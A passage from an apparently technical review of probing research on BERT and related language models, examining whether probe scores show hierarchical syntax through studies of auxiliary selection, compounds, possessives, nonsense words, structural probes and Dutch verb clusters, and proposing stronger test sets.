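| "Himself" and similar | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.663 |
| "Him" and similar | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.691 |

The linked noun always scores higher than the other noun, but the other noun also scores higher than a random one, so the embeddings reflect both. After a relative clause, the subject scores only 0.016 higher than the other noun.

The verb results rule out "the nearest noun" as the main influence, but not "the first noun", because the subject came first in every sentence. "The dog's bee near the cat is small" would separate all three possibilities, because "dog" is the first noun, "bee" is the subject and "cat" is nearest the verb. The pronoun results are stronger on this point. In "the person believes that the politician loves himself", the pronoun refers to the second noun, but with "him" it refers to the first, so neither order nor distance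 explains both cases.

*Perturbed Masking* (2020) also works without a classifier. It hides words from BERT, measures how much this changes the representations of other words, and builds a parse tree from these influences. On short newspaper sentences, the best trees had about 59% of their links right, compared with 17% for a BERT with random weights. But a rule that always links a word to its neighbour did only modestly worse than the best trees, so a random-weight control can't replace a linear baseline.

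### Training on artificial errors, testing on human judgments

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in newer models. The researchers trained linear probes to separate ordinary sentences from damaged copies. They made the copies from 50,000 sentences by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. They then tested the probes on three benchmarks labelled by people: BLiMP, which has pairs of nearly identical sentences; CoLA, which has single sentences; and SyntaxGym.

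The rival explanation was that the probe detects improbable text, so the probe was compared with the probability that the language model assigns to each sentence. The scores below, for Llama-3.1-8B, are the chance that a random grammatical sentence ranks above a random ungrammatical one, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Probe | Sentence probability |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 0.76 | 0.60–0.61 |
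| CoLA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.68–0.70 |
| SyntaxGym | 0.61–0.66 | 0.51–0.55 |

Wang and colleagues also tested sentences that are all grammatical but differ in plausibility, such as an actor winning an award versus a battle. On these sentences, the probes did worse than probability, as they should if they respond mainly to grammar. Like a disambiguating sentence, this check can distinguish the two explanations because they predict opposite results.

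The Llama probe's advantage over probability varies by construction. When choosing the better sentence in each BLiMP pair, the probe was right on 94% of subject–verb agreement pairs, compared with 82% for probability. On pairs that test ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words, the probe was right on 78%, compared with 86% for probability.

As a supervised comparison, Wang and colleagues trained probes on BLiMP and tested them on the damaged sentences. These probes scored 0.97 or 0.98 in all six models, while probes trained on the damaged sentences scored 0.71 to 0.79 on BLiMP. Probes transferred much better from subtle errors to crude ones than the reverse, as Kunz and Kuhlmann's results would suggest.

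## What a high score does and does not show

BERT-base's probes picked the main auxiliary in nearly every complex sentence from layer 4 to layer 11. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT encodes hierarchical structure. Their argument has five steps:

1. The probe reads one embedding at a time, so it cannot work out how the words of a sentence relate to each other.
2. In the training sentences the first auxiliary is always the main auxiliary, so the labels don't favour the hierarchical rule over the linear one.
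3. On the generalization set, the probe still picks the main auxiliary.
4. So the embedding of "will" must already contain something that sets it apart from the embedding of "can".
5. That something is information about the main clause.

Steps 1 and 2 are true by design, and step 3 is the measured result. Step 4 follows from them because a word and its position are not enough to pass, so BERT's layers must have added whatever else the embedding contains. Step 5 is weak because any property that goes together with being the main auxiliary in both the training and test sentences would produce the same score.

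Even if step 5 is right, it covers only one property, and only in statements that have one of four auxiliaries and whose subject contains a single relative clause beginning with "who" or "that". Later summaries are broader. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, a review for philosophers and linguists, cites the result as evidence that BERT "encodes hierarchical rather than merely linear structure". That is fair if it means that BERT encodes at least one hierarchical feature, but a reader could easily take it to mean that BERT encodes the whole parse.

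### A counting rule for the main auxiliary

A property that requires only counting could replace "main auxiliary" in step 5. It picks out the first auxiliary in the sentence that has the same number of auxiliaries and relative pronouns ("who" or "that") before it.

| Sentence | Auxiliary | Auxiliaries before | Relative pronouns before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat will comfort the fish that can swim (training) | will | 0 | 0 | picked |
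| | can | 1 | 1 | equal, but not the first |
| the cat that can swim will sleep (test) | can | 0 | 1 | rejected |
| | will | 1 | 1 | picked |
| the cat that the dog can hurt will comfort the fish that could sleep (test) | can | 0 | 1 | rejected |
| | will | 1 | 1 | picked |
| | could | 2 | 2 | equal, but not the first |

The counting rule is right on every sentence the printed grammar can produce. In that grammar, each relative clause has one relative pronoun and, later, one auxiliary. An auxiliary inside the subject's relative clause therefore has more relative pronouns than auxiliaries before it, while the main auxiliary has an equal number of each before it.

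Nesting one relative clause inside another doesn't expose the rule. In "the cat that the dog that can swim will hurt could sleep", there are 0 auxiliaries and 2 pronouns before "can", 1 auxiliary and 2 pronouns before "will", and 2 of each before "could", which is the main auxiliary.

The difference between the two counts is the number of relative clauses whose auxiliary has not yet appeared. It measures depth, but a program that stores only this number has no record of which words belong together.

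BERT is a transformer, and transformers can learn to count even when a hierarchical rule would fit the training data equally well. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could check the nesting or compare the two totals. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. On strings with equal totals but bad nesting, such as ")(", some networks applied the nesting rule, others compared totals, and a few used only the first symbol. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either nesting or counting.

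Even the nesting rule in that experiment requires only a running count. A string is properly nested if, reading left to right, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones and the totals match at the end. A network could therefore follow the rule perfectly without representing which parenthesis closes which.

These were tiny networks trained only on parentheses, so they don't show that BERT counts. There is also reason to doubt that the counting rule explains BERT's score. In the training sentences, the two counts are equal for every auxiliary, including "can" in "the fish that can swim", so training on the labels doesn't teach the probe to use the counts to tell auxiliaries apart. BERT's layers would have to apply the whole rule, including the part about being first, and encode the result in the embedding.

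### Rules that the training sentences would teach

A more local rule, which rejects an auxiliary if the nearest auxiliary or relative pronoun before it is a relative pronoun, doesn't have this problem. In "the cat that can swim will sleep", the rule rejects "can" because the nearest such word before it is "that", and accepts "will" because the nearest one is "can". The training sentences teach this rule, because "can" in "the cat will comfort the fish that can swim" comes after "that" and has the label 0. One attention head that finds the nearest of these words could supply the information the rule needs, and BERT-base's first three layers still encode positions almost perfectly.

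A probe could also learn from the same labels to reject any auxiliary inside a relative clause. That rule refers to phrase structure, so a probe that followed it would still be evidence that BERT encodes some hierarchical information. But an auxiliary outside a relative clause is not always in the main clause. In "if the dog can swim the cat will sleep", neither auxiliary is in a relative clause, and only "will" is in the main clause.

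McCoy and colleagues, whose idea for the test Lin and colleagues adopted, had already described the view that a learner may arrive at the hierarchical rule through weaker biases or through biases unrelated to syntax.

### Rival rules for compounds

A probe can pass the compound test by picking the last noun in the first unbroken run of nouns. In "the bee can sting" the run is "bee", and in "the queen bee can sting" it is "queen bee", so the rule picks "bee" both times. This rule requires some local grouping but no information about clauses or subjects.

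The run-of-nouns rule also predicts BERT-base's pattern of results, in which the probes did well on compounds and poorly on possessives. In "the queen's bee can sting", the "'s" interrupts the run of nouns, so the rule gives "queen" instead of "bee". Lin and colleagues' explanation, that BERT may treat "'s" as "is", also fits this pattern. A count of the wrong answers would at least show whether the probes usually picked "queen", as the rule predicts.

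The vocabulary clue is a more basic problem. All six compounds in the printed grammar begin with a word that never occurs in training, so the probe could avoid "queen" simply because no similar word was ever labeled 1.

The short list also makes the score look better supported than it is. If the 10,000 test sentences use the six compounds equally often, a probe that always gets one wrong scores 83%, so a near-perfect score means only that the probe gets those six compounds right.

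BERT-base's scores in the lowest layers are some evidence against the vocabulary explanation. If unfamiliarity were a sufficient clue, a probe on the pre-embeddings could already pass, but Lin and colleagues describe an early rise in accuracy over BERT-base's layers. However, that probe may favour early words so strongly that "queen" scores highest despite being unfamiliar, and this preference would weaken as the layers lose positional information.

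These objections are based on the grammars printed in the paper's appendix, but the sentences Lin and colleagues used may have been more varied. One of their examples is "the bee can sting the boy", although "boy" is not in the printed vocabulary. If the training nouns included people, "queen" would have been less unusual. Readers can check this in the code released with the paper.

### What a defender can reply

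Any finite set of sentences fits some rival rule, so listing rivals doesn't by itself refute anything. A defender of the original conclusion can point out that each of these rules makes wrong predictions about some sentences, so further test sentences can rule them out one at a time.

A defender of the hierarchical explanation can also point to the variety of constructions, an argument that Warstadt and Bowman put in terms of probability. Counting relative pronouns doesn't help with "queen bee", and runs of nouns don't help with auxiliaries. The rival explanation therefore needs a separate accidental cue for each construction, whereas the hierarchical explanation needs only one assumption. If there is a one-in-three chance that some accidental cue gives the right answer in any given construction, the chance that this happens in all of five unrelated constructions is 1 in 243.

 

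BERT-base passed two of Lin and colleagues' three tests and BERT-large passed one, so neither model has five such successes yet. The argument therefore supports testing more constructions more than it supports the existing result.

Success on one kind of test sentence may not carry over to another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven datasets that differed from the training data. One model with 30 billion parameters scored 86.0% on one of these datasets and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. After accounting for accuracy on the original task, they found that doing better on one dataset sometimes went with doing better on another and sometimes with doing worse, with no pattern across models. Although fine-tuning models on this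 task is very different from probing BERT, relying on a single test set is risky in both cases.

### A stronger test set

The training set can stay as it is, because only the test sentences need to distinguish the hierarchical rule from the alternatives. The table gives each rule's answer for four new types of sentence. If a rule allows two auxiliaries, a probe that follows it must choose between them in some other way.

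| Test sentence | Correct | Counting rule | Nearest-word rule | Outside a relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat that the dog that can swim will hurt could sleep | could | could | will or could | could |
| the cat the dog can hurt will sleep | will | can | can or will | will |
| the cat that can swim and could sleep will cry | will | could | could or will | will |
| if the dog can swim the cat will sleep | will | can | can or will | can or will |

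Nested clauses help rule out the nearest-word rule but not the counting rule. Dropping the relative pronoun, as in the second sentence, makes both rules fail. Only the last sentence tests whether the probe has found the main clause or only avoids relative clauses. The third sentence helps diagnose errors, because the original linear rule picks "can" and the counting rule picks "could".

To test compounds, an experimenter can combine the grammar's 13 singular animal nouns into 156 ordered pairs, such as "wolf dog" and "dog wolf". All the nouns are familiar from training, and each is the right answer as often as it is the distractor. Adding a phrase before the subject, as in "near the ant the wolf dog can sleep", rules out the run-of-nouns rule, which gives "ant".

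### Nonsense words

Lin and colleagues chose words at random, so their probes got little help from meaning, but many other syntax probes use natural text. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, measured how much such probes depend on meaning. They used "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's poem, which replace many ordinary words with made-up ones but keep the grammar intact.

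Researchers trained two kinds of probe on ordinary English web text to recover parse trees from the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They then replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences with made-up words that had suitable English endings, but kept words like "the" and "that". A probe that relied only on grammar should have done equally well on both versions.

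All the probes did worse. One kind found an average of 15.4 percentage points fewer of the correct links between words, although with BERT it still beat a baseline without context by 20.4 points. The other kind predicted how far apart two words are in the tree. BERT's lead in correlation over a baseline that ignores the words fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2 did slightly worse than a rule that links every word to its neighbour.

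Maudslay and Cotterell say they draw no conclusion about BERT from this. They trained their probes on meaningful sentences, so the probes may have used meaning only because it was available. A fair test of BERT would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but they had too few made-up words to do this. Tokenization may have added to the losses. When a model split a word into pieces, they used only the first piece, which may not include the grammatical ending.

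Probe scores fall less when the nonsense is made of real words. Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, replaced words with others that occur in the same grammatical context, and the score of a probe on multilingual BERT fell only from 74.2% to 70.4% on English links. The two studies used different probes and models but the same collection of English text. The contrast suggests that much of the loss on Jabberwocky sentences came from the strange words. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) found that newer models performed better on hierarchical grammars than on linear ones, and that made-up words reduced this advantage but did not eliminate it.

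Nonsense words would add little to the auxiliary test, because a sentence like "The wug that can blick will dax" keeps "that", "can" and "will", and every rule in the table of test sentences still works as well as before. Nonsense words are more useful in studies on natural text. *Derivational Probing* recommends them because meaning may have influenced its own results on BERT.

### A property of a word and a tree

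If a probe passes all of these tests, BERT's embeddings mark which auxiliary belongs to the main clause. This is a hierarchical property of a single word, and a tree contains much more information. For example, "The cat near the dog that can swim will sleep" has two parses, one in which the cat can swim and one in which the dog can. "Will" is the main auxiliary in both, so a probe could score perfectly on the auxiliary test even if BERT did not represent the difference between them.

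The auxiliary test requires only one choice between two words, a much smaller task than picking out a sentence's tree from all the possible ones. Maudslay and Cotterell cite Cayley's formula, by which n words can form nⁿ⁻² different trees if the links have no direction or label. The seven words of "the cat that can swim will sleep" can form 16,807 such trees, though most make no grammatical sense.

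To look for a tree, a probe has to consider pairs of words. The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, learns a matrix B such that for any two words with embeddings hᵢ and hⱼ:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j in the tree

In "the cat will sleep", the links are the–cat, cat–sleep and will–sleep. "The" and "will" are three links apart, although only one word separates them. A program can turn the predicted distances into a tree by choosing the links that connect all the words with the smallest total distance.

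Simple probes that try to recover a sentence's tree do much better than a rule based on word order alone, but they fail on some simple sentences. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that in sentences like "the keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tends to link both "keys" and "cabinet" to the verb. The problem was somewhat milder in BERT-large than in the newer models they tested. The researchers suggest that the errors may come partly from the probes, because most links in the training text connect neighbouring words. Success at finding the main auxiliary therefore doesn't guarantee that a simple probe can recover the rest of the tree.

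*H-Probes* makes the same distinction by looking for depth along a single direction in a model's embeddings and for pairwise distances in a separate subspace. A running count could supply the depth, whereas the full set of distances determines the tree.

Millière, drawing on philosophical theories of representation, uses a stricter sense of "represents". In this sense, a pattern in the model represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, the model uses that information for its task, and the pattern can sometimes misrepresent the feature. A high probe score is evidence for the first condition. Testing the second requires changing the embeddings and checking whether BERT's predictions change with them.

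## What a low score does and does not show

A probe may pick "dog" in "the dog's bee can sting" because BERT's embedding of "bee" contains nothing that marks it as the subject noun. The same error could also occur because BERT marks the subject noun less strongly than the first noun, marks it in a form that a weighted sum can't detect, or mishandles the sentence for some unrelated reason. Different follow-up runs can distinguish these causes.

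| Cause of the low score | Follow-up run | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Another feature is more prominent | Retrain the same probe with a few disambiguating sentences added | Accuracy rises on the generalization set and stays high on the development set |
| The probe can't read the feature's form | Train a probe with a hidden layer on disambiguating sentences | Only the larger probe succeeds, and it fails on the pre-embeddings |
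| BERT mishandles the test sentences | Test sentences with the same unfamiliar construction for which both rules agree | The probe fails on these too |
| The structure is absent | All of the above | No probe does better than on the pre-embeddings, and the sentences cause no other trouble |

Experimenters conclude that information is absent by elimination, when the types of probe they have tried score low. This conclusion applies only to those types of probe and only to single embeddings, not to the sentence as a whole.

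### Retraining on a few disambiguating sentences

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, developed a version of the retraining run for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They took test sets on which these models did badly, continued training on a small number of examples from each set, and then measured accuracy on both the new and the original kind of sentence. There were three outcomes:

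- Accuracy recovered. Adding "and true is true" to a sentence had misled a model called ESIM, but 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap. The original training data had simply lacked such sentences.
- Nothing changed. Misspelled words remained difficult, which points to a weakness in the model.
- Accuracy rose on the new sentences and fell on the original ones. This happened with numerical reasoning, where three simple rules could answer over 80% of the questions, so the model had probably learned similar shortcuts.

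The result is easier to interpret for a probe on BERT because BERT's weights stay fixed, so any feature the retrained probe uses was already in the embeddings.

The two-number illustration from the section on training shows that little retraining might be needed. If the hierarchical feature has size 1, the linear feature has size 2, and the probe's weights on them are 1 and 2, then in "the cat that can meow will sleep", "can" gets a raw score of 4 and "will" gets 1. With b fixed at zero and a learning rate of 0.1, eight steps of gradient descent on this sentence are enough to give "will" the higher score. Both weights are still positive, so the probe still gets the ambiguous sentences right.

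If the hierarchical feature has size zero, the probe can only learn to avoid the first auxiliary. That helps with the test sentence, but it makes the probe pick "can" in the training sentence "the cat will comfort the fish that can swim". The experimenter therefore has to check the development set again after retraining. As a baseline, the experimenter should also retrain a probe on the pre-embeddings in the same way.

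The number of disambiguating sentences added matters too. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) shows that the feature a learner prefers can depend on how much training data it has. Testing with 10, 100 and 1,000 added sentences would be more informative than testing with one arbitrary number.

### A form that the probe can't read

Suppose BERT marked the main auxiliary with a 1 in some sentences and a −1 in others, and every other auxiliary with a 0. These values would identify the main auxiliary, but no single weight could give it the highest score every time. A probe with a hidden layer could learn to ignore the sign.

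Lepori and McCoy ran into a related problem when they tried ordinary classifiers before using similarity analysis. They joined BERT's embedding of a verb, v, to a ready-made vector g for another word in the sentence, and trained a classifier to judge whether that word was the verb's subject:

score = σ(w₁ · g + w₂ · v + b)

The classifier did no better than always giving the more common answer, and its formula is the likely reason. Within a sentence, v is the same for every candidate word, so w₂ · v changes all their scores by the same amount. The ranking therefore depends only on g, and the classifier must rank "doctors" above "cars" in every sentence or in none. The similarity analysis did find that the subject influences BERT's embedding of the verb, so the classifier's failure was not evidence that this information was missing. A probe that multiplies g and v, with a score such as gᵀMv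 for a learned matrix M, could at least express a match between them.

A feature's form and its prominence can be hard to separate. Hermann and colleagues describe earlier work in which image models sometimes relied on a feature that was linearly related to the labels instead of a more predictive one that was nonlinearly related. A larger probe trained on the ambiguous set might therefore still pick the linear rule, even if it could read the hierarchical feature. Training the probe on sentences that distinguish the two rules removes that possibility.

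### Sentences that BERT mishandles

BERT's own predictions can also fail on generated sentences. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, hid a verb and compared the probabilities BERT-base gave its singular and plural forms. They used sensible sentences written for earlier research, matching ones from Wikipedia, and nonsense sentences with the same grammar but random words.

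BERT did well on the sensible sentences. On the nonsense sentences, it usually still did well if no misleading noun came between the subject and the verb. When there was one, as in "the passion that identifies the sellers binds", accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. Replacing the words nearest the verb generally lowered accuracy more than replacing the subject did, although words inside the relative clause should have no effect on agreement.

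Lin and colleagues also chose words at random, which produced sentences with implausible meanings. This can't explain all their low scores, because their probes found the main auxiliary in sentences that were just as implausible, but it could still have contributed to the errors on nouns.

Lasri and colleagues also tested a fix that is useful for the possessive sentences. BERT did badly on nonsense versions of "the boy knows the girls play", where "the girls" can at first look like the object of "knows". Accuracy recovered when they added "that" after the first verb, which rules out this reading. If a local ambiguity causes a failure, removing the ambiguity should prevent it.

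A fill-in-the-blank test can't replace follow-up runs of the probe itself. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* tested whether a probe recovered a sentence's key grammatical link and whether the model preferred that sentence to an ungrammatical version. In difficult constructions, the two results matched only 40 to 60% of the time across 32 models. A model can therefore handle a sentence correctly even when a probe fails on it.

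### Possessives and the contracted verb

Lin and colleagues suggest that BERT may read the "'s" in "the queen's bee can sting" as "is". "Queen" would then look like a subject with its own verb. They add that BERT would then be relying on local cues instead of representing the structure of the whole sentence in a unified way.

A probe could also score low even if BERT's embeddings mark the correct subject noun. The possessors in the printed grammar are 13 singular animal nouns, all of which also occur as subject nouns in the training sentences. In "the dog's bee can sting", "dog" is the first noun, follows "the", and is often the right answer in training. "Bee" follows "'s", which never occurs in the training sentences. A probe could choose "dog" instead of "bee" for these reasons.

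Research on BERT's attention gives some evidence against the idea that BERT reads the possessive "'s" as a contracted verb. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated the word each attention head weighted most as that head's prediction of a grammatical link. One head in layer 7 of BERT-base linked possessors to what they possessed with 80.5% accuracy in newspaper text, compared with 47.7% for always choosing the next word. The link ran from the "'s" itself, which Clark and colleagues counted as correct.

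Clark and colleagues' figure also includes pronouns such as "his", which are presumably easier. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for the same newspaper collection, which imply that about 52% of possessors carry a possessive ending. If Clark and colleagues' sentences had the same mix and the head was right about every pronoun, it must have been right about roughly 63% of the possessors with an ending. BERT-base therefore often connects "'s" to the following noun in a way that fits a possessive better than a verb. This doesn't show that it marks "bee" as the subject of "can sting", or that it does as well on nonsense sentences about animals.

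Small changes to the sentences would separate the two explanations:

| Test sentence | If BERT reads "'s" as "is" | If the probe prefers a familiar first noun |
|---|---|---|
| the dog's bee can sting | picks "dog" | picks "dog" |
| the dogs' bee can sting | improves | still picks "dogs" |
| the dog's own bee can sting | improves | still picks "dog" |
| the doctor's bee can sting | still picks "doctor" | improves |
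| the bee of the dog can sting | picks "bee" | picks "bee" |

The plural "dogs'" has only an apostrophe, which can't stand for "is". "Own" keeps the "'s" but makes the possessive reading clear, much as "that" did for Lasri and colleagues. "Doctor" doesn't occur in the printed training vocabulary, so it removes the advantage of familiarity.

"The bee of the dog" can't distinguish between the explanations, because it puts the correct noun first and removes the "'s". It is still a useful control, since a failure here would mean that possession itself, or the new word "of", causes errors. If none of the changes to the possessor improves the score, the probe may be using a more general rule, such as picking the first noun whether or not it is familiar.

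The existing test sentences may already contain some evidence, because Lin and colleagues allowed chains of possessives. In "the dog's cat's bee can sleep", a preference for the first noun would lead BERT to choose "dog". Reading "'s" as "is" could lead it to choose either "dog" or "cat", since both come just before an "'s". Frequent choices of "cat" would therefore support Lin and colleagues' explanation.

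Retraining the probe on a few sentences with possessives would show whether the embeddings contain a usable feature for "bee". But if possessives occurred only in subjects, the probe could learn to pick any noun after "'s". The added sentences should include some like "the bee can hurt the dog's ant", where "ant" follows "'s" but is labeled 0.

### BERT-large and the object noun

BERT-large's errors on compounds, which went to the object noun instead of the distractor, don't have to mean that the probe classified that noun as the subject. The highest score in a sentence wins, however low it is. These invented scores show how "ant" could win without its own score changing:

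| Sentence | queen | bee | ant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the bee can hurt the ant | – | 0.98 | 0.03 | bee |
| the queen bee can hurt the ant | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | ant |

In this example, the compound makes both of its nouns look unlike the subjects in the training sentences, so "ant" scores highest only because the other two nouns score lower. "Queen" might score low because it is unfamiliar, and "bee" because no training sentence has another noun directly before the subject noun. Real scores would test this explanation. If "ant" scored 0.9, the problem would instead be that the probe had confused the object with the subject.

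Mislabeled tokens or one unlucky training run probably don't explain BERT-large's low score. Labels on the wrong tokens would probably have lowered BERT-base's score too, since Lin and colleagues used the same sentences and the lower-case version of both models. They also trained a separate probe for each of BERT-large's 24 layers, and accuracy was poor throughout.

A useful next test is "the bee can hurt the queen bee", where the hierarchical and linear rules both pick the first "bee" and the object is a compound. If BERT-large's probes also fail on this sentence, compounds disrupt them regardless of which rule they follow. If they succeed, the problem is specific to compounds in subject position, and retraining the probes on a few sentences with such subjects would show whether a simple probe can find the right noun.

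Testing BERT-large on the compounds of two familiar nouns proposed earlier, such as "wolf dog", would also help explain its failure. If its score recovered, that would suggest that the unfamiliar first words caused the failure. It would also mean that the vocabulary clue that may have helped BERT-base on compounds had hurt BERT-large.

### Verb clusters in Dutch

Probes trained on ordinary text can fail in similar ways. Kogkalidis and Wijnholds (2022), in *Discontinuous Constituency and BERT*, tested whether two Dutch models, BERTje and RobBERT, match verbs to their subjects in sentences with a word order that English grammar doesn't allow. In a construction called verb raising, Dutch can put several nouns in a row and then several verbs. Translated word for word, one example is "the teacher sees the student the dog the exercises teach eat". The student teaches and the dog eats, so lines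 drawn from these two subjects to their verbs would cross.

They also tested control verbs, such as "promise" and "ask". In "the student promises the teacher to study", the first noun names the person who will study, but in "the teacher asks the student to study", the second noun does. Both sentences have the same word order, so who studies depends on the meaning of the verb.

Their probe combined the embeddings in each noun or verb phrase into a single vector. It compared each verb with every noun phrase in the sentence and chose the best match. They trained it on 10,000 sentences of ordinary Dutch and tested it on generated ones, averaging the results over three seeds. The last two rows of the table give accuracy after extra training on generated sentences.

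| Test | BERTje | RobBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Dutch | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| Control verbs | 48.0% | 40.6% |
| Verb raising | 43.1% | 29.2% |
| Control verbs, after extra training | 92.4% | 61.6% |
| Verb raising, after extra training | 68.5% | 36.7% |

Accuracy fell as sentences became more complex. For verb raising, BERTje's accuracy dropped from 75.6% with two nouns (chance is 50%) to 25.5% with five (chance is 20%).

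Kogkalidis and Wijnholds infer from RobBERT's errors on verb raising that its probe treated the noun directly before the verbs as the subject, which is a linear rule. At the deepest level of a sentence, the probe was right about 89.1% of intransitive verbs, where that noun is the subject, but only 24.3% of transitive verbs, where it is the object. BERTje's accuracy was almost the same for intransitive and transitive verbs, at 53.4% and 53.8%, so this rule doesn't explain its low score.

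The answers also depended on particular words. When Kogkalidis and Wijnholds changed only the vocabulary of a control-verb sentence, BERTje gave its most common answer for each verb 68.4% of the time on average. A probe that followed one structural or linear rule would have given the same answer every time.

Kogkalidis and Wijnholds conclude that neither model has learned to represent subjects in these constructions. Their extra training doesn't settle this, because it changed the weights of both the models and the probes. BERTje's recovery to 92.4% on control verbs could come from information that was already in its embeddings or from new learning. Retraining only the probe would distinguish between these explanations.

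The extra training also used one sentence from each of the 307 control-verb patterns and 30 verb-raising patterns in the test set. A model could therefore have learned where the subject appears in each pattern. Kogkalidis and Wijnholds had trained the original probes on ordinary text partly to avoid this shortcut. A better experiment would leave some patterns out of the extra training and test on those.

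### Structural probes and distance

The structural probe, which the previous section introduced as a way to look for a whole parse tree, has a different weakness. For a sentence of n words, its training loss is:

loss = (1/n²) Σ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

The sum runs over all pairs of words, B is the matrix that the probe learns, hᵢ and hⱼ are the embeddings of words i and j, and d(i, j) is the true number of links between those words. The score is the share of true links that appear in the predicted tree.

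Diego-Simón and colleagues trained their structural probes on English web text, using layer 16 of BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. These probes lost accuracy with distance and tended to link the verb to both nouns in sentences like "the mouse by the cat moves". Because a tree can't contain a loop, these two links rule out the correct one between "mouse" and "cat".

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest two possible causes besides training text dominated by links between neighbouring words. The models may store syntax in a nonlinear form that B can't recover, or they may not represent it accurately. They also suggest that putting a sentence after a well-designed prompt could produce richer embeddings.

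Some of the lost accuracy comes from the probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested a "polar" probe, which learns the type and direction of each link as well as the distance. Its accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's as words got farther apart, although both used the same embeddings. The structural probe must therefore have missed some of the information in them.

A simple preference for neighbours can't explain all the errors, however. The polar probe did worse when the misleading noun had the same number as the subject, as in "the mouse by the cat moves", than when it differed, as in "the mouse by the cats moves". The distances between the words are the same in both sentences. The probe seems to use agreement as a clue, which doesn't help when both nouns could agree with the verb.

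Vigneaux, Robert Frank (who also co-wrote *Open Sesame*) and colleagues measured the effect of distance separately for 42 types of grammatical link. Their structural probe recovered 81.5% of links at the best point in BERT-base. Accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points with each doubling of a link type's typical distance. It was also lower when a wider variety of words could be the head, the word on which the other depends. These two factors and the spread of distances explained 74% of the variation in accuracy between link types. GPT-2, GPT-J-6B and two newer relatives of BERT showed similar patterns.

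In BERT-base, accuracy hardly fell with distance for links between a verb and the verb of its object clause, like "think" and "needs" in "I think he needs cookies". This type of link covered the widest range of distances, so a probe equally biased against distance for every type of link should have done worse on the longer examples here too.

To check that their measurements didn't create the distance effect, Vigneaux and colleagues repeated the analysis on a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words. The effect disappeared. But this probe recovered only 9.3% of links at best, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

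Diego-Simón and colleagues propose training probes on controlled sentences with more long and deeply nested links. An experimenter could keep the model fixed and train one probe on ordinary text and another on sentences with equal numbers of short and long links. If only the second probe recovers the link between "mouse" and "moves", the training text caused the error. If both fail, the next step is to try a nonlinear probe before attributing the error to the model.

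## Training the whole model on the ambiguous sentences

Lin and colleagues kept BERT's weights fixed, so their probes could use only features already in its embeddings. An experimenter can also train the whole model on ambiguous sentences, either from random weights or by fine-tuning a model already trained on ordinary text. The generalization set then shows which rule training tends to produce when the data fit both.

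This can give a different answer from a probe. In the two-number illustration with h = 2 and l = 1, a probe trained by gradient descent always gives "will" four times the raw score of "can" in the test sentence. Suppose the model can also rescale its features, so that each has a trainable multiplier (a₁ or a₂) that starts at 1:

raw score = w₁ · a₁ · h + w₂ · a₂ · l

The larger feature gets the larger weight, so its multiplier grows faster, which in turn makes its weight grow faster. By the time the model gives "will" in "the cat will sleep" a probability of 99.8%, the ratio in the test sentence has risen from 4 : 1 to about 7 : 1. A real network can also build features that its embeddings lacked. The score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show whether the original embeddings contained the feature.

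### Networks trained from scratch

In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions. In each network, an encoder read the statement word by word and compressed it into a vector, and a decoder wrote out the question. They tried three kinds of recurrent unit, the component that updates a network's memory after each word: the simple recurrent network (SRN), the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and long short-term memory (LSTM). They tested each kind with and without attention, which lets the decoder look back at the encoder's earlier states. They also used two versions of the language and trained each combination from 100 random starts, for a total of 1,200 networks.

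Even the best architecture got only about 13% of the test questions entirely right, so McCoy and colleagues scored the first word of each question to see which auxiliary the network had moved. Only the GRU with attention strongly preferred the main auxiliary. The GRU without attention and most of the LSTMs moved the first auxiliary nearly every time. The SRNs had little preference and often began the question with an auxiliary that wasn't in the statement.

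A network can move the right auxiliary without having learned the whole rule. The GRUs with attention moved the main auxiliary to the front and deleted it from its old position only 3% of the time. In 24% of their outputs, they moved the main auxiliary but deleted the other one, as in "could his newt who giggle could swim". Crain and Nakayama never observed this error in children.

In 2020, McCoy and colleagues compared location-based attention with content-based attention. The attention weights depend on the content at each position only in the content-based kind. The table gives the median percentage of test questions that began with the main auxiliary, over 100 networks per design.

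| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | did not learn the task | 43 | 64 |
| GRU | 1 | 78 | 17 |
| LSTM | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Six of the eight designs that learned the task preferred the first auxiliary. SRNs with content-based attention ranged from 17% to 90%, although they differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples.

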